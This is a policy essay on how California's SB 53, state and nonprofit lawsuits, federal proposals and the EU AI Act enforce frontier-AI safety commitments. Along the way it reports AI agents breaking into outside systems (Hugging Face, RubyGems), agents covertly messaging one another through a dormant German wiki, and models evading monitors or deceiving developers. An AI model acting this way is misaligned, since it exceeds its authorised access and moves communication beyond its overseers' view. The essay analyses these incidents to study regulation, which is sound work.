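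A developer may have to report only a small part of what goes wrong. OpenAI told the attorney general's investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of these may have been minor, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Outsiders can't tell which of the summer's incidents OpenAI or its rivals reported to the emergency office, because the statute exempts the reports from California's public records law. The office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

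Employees could reveal some of what the reports leave out. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain staff for telling the authorities, or a suitable manager, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across suspicious messages while repairing a training cluster might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

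### The incentive to promise less

A company that is legally bound by its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose one developer promises to suspend any model within 24 hours of an unauthorised intrusion, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If each has ten intrusions in a year and takes more than a day to act on three of them, the first has broken its framework three times and risks $3 million in penalties. The second risks nothing under its framework for the same conduct. In the earlier inequality, SB 53 raises P above zero but also gives companies a reason to choose wording that lowers q, the chance that someone establishes a breach.

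In December 2025 Anthropic separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In a list quoted by Zvi, Nathan Calvin criticised the framework as a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Calvin works for Encode, which the California Legislature's analysis names as one of the bill's three sponsors.

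According to Zvi's summary of his reply, Amodei said the separate document was necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The defence has some merit, because the Responsible Scaling Policy contains ambitious goals that Anthropic may miss, and if the state could fine it for each miss, it would probably publish less ambitious ones. But the arrangement means that the state does not enforce the document with the fuller commitments. Zvi concluded that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

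Even if a company keeps two documents, the ban on misleading statements might apply to the voluntary one, for example if Anthropic described a safeguard in its policy that it did not use. But the ban applies to false descriptions, and a vague intention is hard to prove false. It would be better for the law to set a minimum for what a framework must promise, including at least one trigger that an outsider can check. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

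### Complaints and enforcement in 2026

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires before large-scale internal use of a model with that rating.

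OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, but OpenAI's is not absurd. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write them clearly. No court has yet ruled on this, because only the attorney general can sue under the law and he has not publicly done so.

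In September the group complained again, this time about the Astra models. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This dispute should be easier to resolve than the February one, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

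As of early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta does not seem to have brought a case under SB 53. The first page of his November complaint against OpenAI cites only older laws. Investigations take time, so a first year without a case is not very surprising. There is also no ruling yet on what any framework requires, despite two public complaints and the intrusions over the summer.

### A $1 million penalty and a six-week delay

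The maximum penalty is small compared with the cost of a pause. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $59 billion of revenue for 2025 from Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's AI models along with ordinary computing services. Six weeks of that revenue is about $6.8 billion (59 × 6/52). The table assumes that delaying a new model by six weeks would lose Google a certain share of this amount, and shows how many separate violations, each penalised at the maximum, would cost as much.

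| Share of cloud revenue lost | Revenue lost in six weeks | Violations of SB 53 needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6.8 million | 7 |
| 1% | $68 million | 68 |
| 5% | $340 million | 340 |

Nobody outside Google knows the right share, and some customers would just buy later. But if the share were 5 per cent and only a tenth of the lost revenue would have been profit, the delay would still cost 34 times the maximum penalty for one violation, so a developer interested only in money would break its promise and pay the penalty.

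The size of the penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If a company used a model for 42 days when its framework required a suspension, the attorney general might call each day a violation and ask for $42 million, while the company would argue that it made one decision and so committed one violation. A proven breach would also damage the company's reputation, and a large business customer might care about the breach even if the penalty had little effect on the company's finances.

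SB 1047's largest penalties would have risen with the cost of training the model, whereas SB 53's maximum is fixed. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

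New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The amount in the last row of the table is about 114 times that maximum. The shorter deadline is probably the more useful change, since an early report gives other potential victims a chance to protect themselves. Ziosi says that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois (SB 315).

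### Deception law

Bonta's deception claim does not depend on SB 53. His complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests took place under strict control and constant oversight while, in the words of the California Department of Justice, it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If he proves this, he does not need to show that the assurances were a contract or that OpenAI's framework covered the July tests.

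Under California's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can seek a court order and the surrender of profits, neither of which SB 53 offers. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how violations are counted. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against the OpenAI Foundation and once against the company, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled. If a million customers were misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant, far more than any likely penalty under SB 53.

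His nuisance claim does not depend on deception. A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a similar claim against companies that had promoted lead paint knowing it was dangerous, and the remedy was a fund to clean up old houses. An order governing how a company tests software it is still inventing would be much harder to write and supervise.

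Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A lawsuit gives the state stronger means of obtaining records. This may matter more than the penalties, because a developer that must hand over its internal messages will find it harder to dispute what it knew and when.

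An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. For a first offence it usually seeks an order, with civil penalties if the company breaks it. It could therefore make a voluntary promise binding by settling a case on condition that the developer keeps the promise. The agency has not announced any such settlement with an AI developer over misalignment.

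### Shareholders and victims

Investors can also sue over false statements. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, and a buyer who can trace shares to the offering could sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive. For most later statements, an investor would have to prove intent or recklessness. In an invented example, a developer tells investors that it suspends any model that disables its own logs, but secretly keeps such a model running. When the truth comes out, the shares fall from $100 to $90. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $100 could claim about $10,000.

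Deceived investors can claim compensation for a fall in the share price. That could add up to a very large sum across millions of shares, and executives take such claims seriously. But if the deception had little effect on the share price, investors could recover little, however dangerous the model. Shareholders might equally object to a pause that cost them money. Frank warnings also protect the company, unless they present something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

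A person or company that an AI agent injures can sue the developer for negligence, but must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose stopping a test costs $50,000 and continuing carries a 1 per cent chance of $20 million in damage to another company. The expected damage is $200,000, so a careful developer would stop.

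A published framework can help the victim's case. If a developer promised to pause a run within 30 minutes of an alert but then let it continue for a day, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness, though not as proof. A jury could weigh industry practice in the same way, so each company that adopts a good safeguard makes it harder for the others to call that safeguard unreasonable.

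However, liability comes too late for the worst harms. Victims must first suffer damage and then show that the developer's conduct caused it, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer would also leave most victims unpaid. In his November essay, Amodei opposed weakening existing liability and wrote that obeying an AI law should not by itself protect a company from a claim. He also wrote that liability alone is not enough. Zvi quotes both passages and agrees.

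### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue that the companies violate the Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of their own computers. They cite as evidence the recent cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

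The four groups must first show that the companies' conduct caused them to lose money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms that the companies threaten. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case brought by a medical association against an insurer, which makes the claim more plausible. The groups could succeed even though Musk's route was doubtful, because they do not claim to enforce a charity's promises.

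The order the plaintiffs want is far more ambitious than their standing argument. It would require a judge to halt the main product line of five very large companies over harms that have mostly not happened yet, and the judge might well decide that the legislature should make that choice. The companies' own warnings are awkward for them, but saying that an industry is dangerous does not establish that a particular company has acted unlawfully. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking ability on machines that can reach the internet, would fit the evidence better. Swenson reported that none of the companies had immediately commented. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

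State officials have asked for more limited halts. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and that policies should apply to the whole industry.

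On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints have long passages in common and that the states have the same lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are "aligned with human values", in the words of the Hindustan Times report.

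That would be a court-ordered if-then commitment, with alignment as the condition for continuing. A company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt, which is a much stronger sanction than SB 53's penalty. But a court will punish disobedience only if the order was clear. Nobody has an agreed test for "alignment with human values", so the states would need to replace that phrase with specific evidence, such as an outside evaluator's finding about how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI will surely also object that chatbot advice to teenagers has little connection to a ban on self-improving AI, and the connection is indeed weak.

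### Federal proposals

Congress has not regulated frontier AI. That may change, because Democrats won back control in the November 2026 elections and have stressed the need for regulation, as Swenson reported. President Trump has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. Any bill would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

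Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in his November essay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would mainly produce evidence. SB 53 already requires some risk assessments, and independent auditing would make it harder for a company to judge itself. Zvi doubts this is enough. He thinks an uncooperative company could write a report that met the rules but revealed little, and he asks who would decide whether it was adequate.

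The speed limits avoid the argument over misconfiguration and misalignment because they need no finding that a model is misaligned. If the law required a company to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, an inspector would only need to know when the model was finished and when the company first used it for that work. Companies would probably argue instead about when a model counts as new. A fixed wait would also be the same for a model that had just escaped its sandbox as for one with a clean record, so a good law would add a longer halt when evaluators find something wrong.

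Someone must have the power to order such a halt. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to be able to block model releases. That power would not cover unreleased models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the government would also need to be able to block training and internal use.

Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress that dealt with blocking both development and deployment. Calvin complained that it set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to do either. A high bar is defensible because an administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic had a serious clash with the Department of War in February 2026. But it could also force officials to prove that a catastrophe was coming before they could stop a model that had already deceived its developer. Allowing a short emergency halt on modest evidence, followed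 by a prompt hearing before an independent judge, would address both worries reasonably well.

The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin said some of its language appeared intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. Zvi thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. In November he took a different position, writing that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

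Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, because fifty different reporting deadlines would take effort to meet without making anyone much safer. But the states have so far done almost all the legislating and suing. California Attorney General Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In September he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models. If Congress overrode SB 53 without including its central duty in federal law, developers would again be free to ignore their own frameworks.

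## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers directly, whereas California fines developers for breaking promises they wrote themselves. The Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, restrict or withdraw a model without the developer's consent. The EU agreed the law in 2024, but the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for advanced models, through its AI Office, only since 2 August 2026.

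### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose ones "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities or reach could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

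Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from attackers. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 does not specify when a developer must stop.

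### The decision whether to proceed

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, which requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the chapter lists misalignment and deception among its possible sources.

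A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, though they may also reflect how models tend to behave. At least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached. The signatory then tests the model, adds a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

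Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sets a tier at which a model evades its monitors in 20 per cent of staged sabotage tasks, with a margin of 5 percentage points. A model that evades them in 16 per cent of the tasks is within the margin, so it counts as having reached the tier, and the developer needs the safeguards it promised for that tier.

The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding. It might add safeguards, hold back the release, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on sale, and then assess the risk again. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) notes.

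Samwald and colleagues replaced "without undue delay" with fixed periods for reporting serious incidents. Each period starts on the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
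| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that the reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

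### What signing changes

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55, but must persuade the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The code is not law, so if a signatory broke a commitment, any fine would be for breaching the Act, with the broken commitment as evidence. The Commission can take a company's commitments into account when it sets the fine.

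By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. If one of Meta's models breaks into another company's computer systems, Meta still has to report the serious incident, but it has not agreed to the code's five-day deadline.

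### An invented intrusion

Suppose a developer that sells a model in the EU is testing an unreleased successor on hacking puzzles. On 1 March an agent running on the successor finds a password online, enters the network of a Belgian accounting firm and copies the records of 3,000 clients. On 4 March the developer discovers the breach and stops the test.

The developer's best defence is that the Act does not apply to the successor. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates models on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. But if the successor came from the same large pre-training run as the model on sale, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model already on the market.

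If the developer trained the successor from scratch, the Commission needs a broader argument. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission told Tech Policy Press the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Parts of the Act support this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen well before release. The Act's research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing seems to mean planned trials, which would not include an escape.

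Officials have explained the Commission's position in different ways. One said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the duty to prevent a loss of control would begin only after control was lost. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the rules do not cover research, testing or development at all (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how it applies to unreleased models. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

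The law is even less clear for a model that a developer uses only internally and never intends to sell. The Act's preamble exempts a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them, and it can be cited to support either reading. Signatories of the code have promised not to use a model with unacceptable risk, which appears to include internal use. If the Act does not cover the model, however, the Commission could not fine a signatory for breaking that promise.

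Even if the Act applies, the intrusion may not be a "serious incident". The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It does not mention hacking. Copying 3,000 people's records probably infringes their data protection rights, so this case should qualify. If the agent had logged in and looked around without copying anything, the developer could plausibly argue that nothing serious had happened. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but the developer must still judge which breaches are serious.

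The first report is due by 9 March if the intrusion is a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 19 March if it is only an infringement of rights. If the agent had also shut down part of the power grid, the deadline would have been 6 March. The three days before the developer noticed the intrusion don't count, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

The Commission could then demand documents, and test the model itself if the developer's answers were inadequate. It could go on to require the developer to comply with its duties or add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem.

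A recall would not help here, because nobody has bought the successor. The Commission could restrict the older model only if it found a problem with that model too, and it probably could not stop a training run in California. Pandit also warned that a company could say it had shut down the offending model and moved on to another.

The Commission also has a more promising power: it can accept commitments from a developer and make them legally binding. For example, a developer might offer to run hacking tests without internet access and to suspend, within 24 hours, any model that enters an outsider's network. Once the Commission had made these commitments binding, the developer could not withdraw them unilaterally.

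cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. If a pause would cost it €340 million, the fine alone would justify pausing if the chance of paying it in full was above about 23 per cent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

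The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

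The office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said her staff were still analysing the first replies and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

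Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. Virkkunen described it more modestly in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. By early December, the Commission does not seem to have announced a compulsory evaluation, an order to restrict a model or a fine. It did test Anthropic's Mythos, after US export controls had delayed the testing for months.

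The reporting duty has worked unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also formally reported the intrusion into Hugging Face, although the intrusion did not meet California's threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be.

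In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside researchers revealed the incident, and the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

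Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as confirming a report, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. OpenAI may have sent something that did not count as a formal report under Article 55. The episode is strong evidence of misalignment, yet it caused little of the damage that the Act's definition requires. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Because the Act's definition is so loose, this is largely true even where reporting is compulsory.

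The AI Office has around 125 staff. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, and if the Office did the same at ten developers, it would need 60 people, almost half its staff. It also has many other duties under the Act. Benifei wants it to have more staff, more technical expertise and firmer political backing. Political backing may be the hardest to secure, because most of the developers are American and EU action against technology firms has already angered the US government.

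### Who sets the threshold

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter arguably also contains the firmest commitments in force. Signatories have promised to stop development, sale or use when risk is unacceptable, with no exception for what rivals are doing. Anthropic had signed the code, so dropping its own pledge did not release it from this promise. It could presumably leave the code as well, but the duties in Article 55 would still apply.

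Critics can reply that each company still chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. In the earlier example, a model that evaded its monitors in 30 per cent of tasks would have exceeded the 20 per cent tier. A second company with a tier of 60 per cent could proceed with the same model without extra safeguards, and both companies would have followed their frameworks. A company can also revise its tiers, though it must give the AI Office its reasons.

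The critics are right about how the system works today, but unlike a purely voluntary policy, it lets the Commission reject a company's reasoning, test the model and act on its own findings. The Commission has not publicly rejected any developer's threshold, so nobody knows how lax a threshold can be. It could reduce that doubt without a new law by publishing the least demanding tier for loss of control that it would accept.
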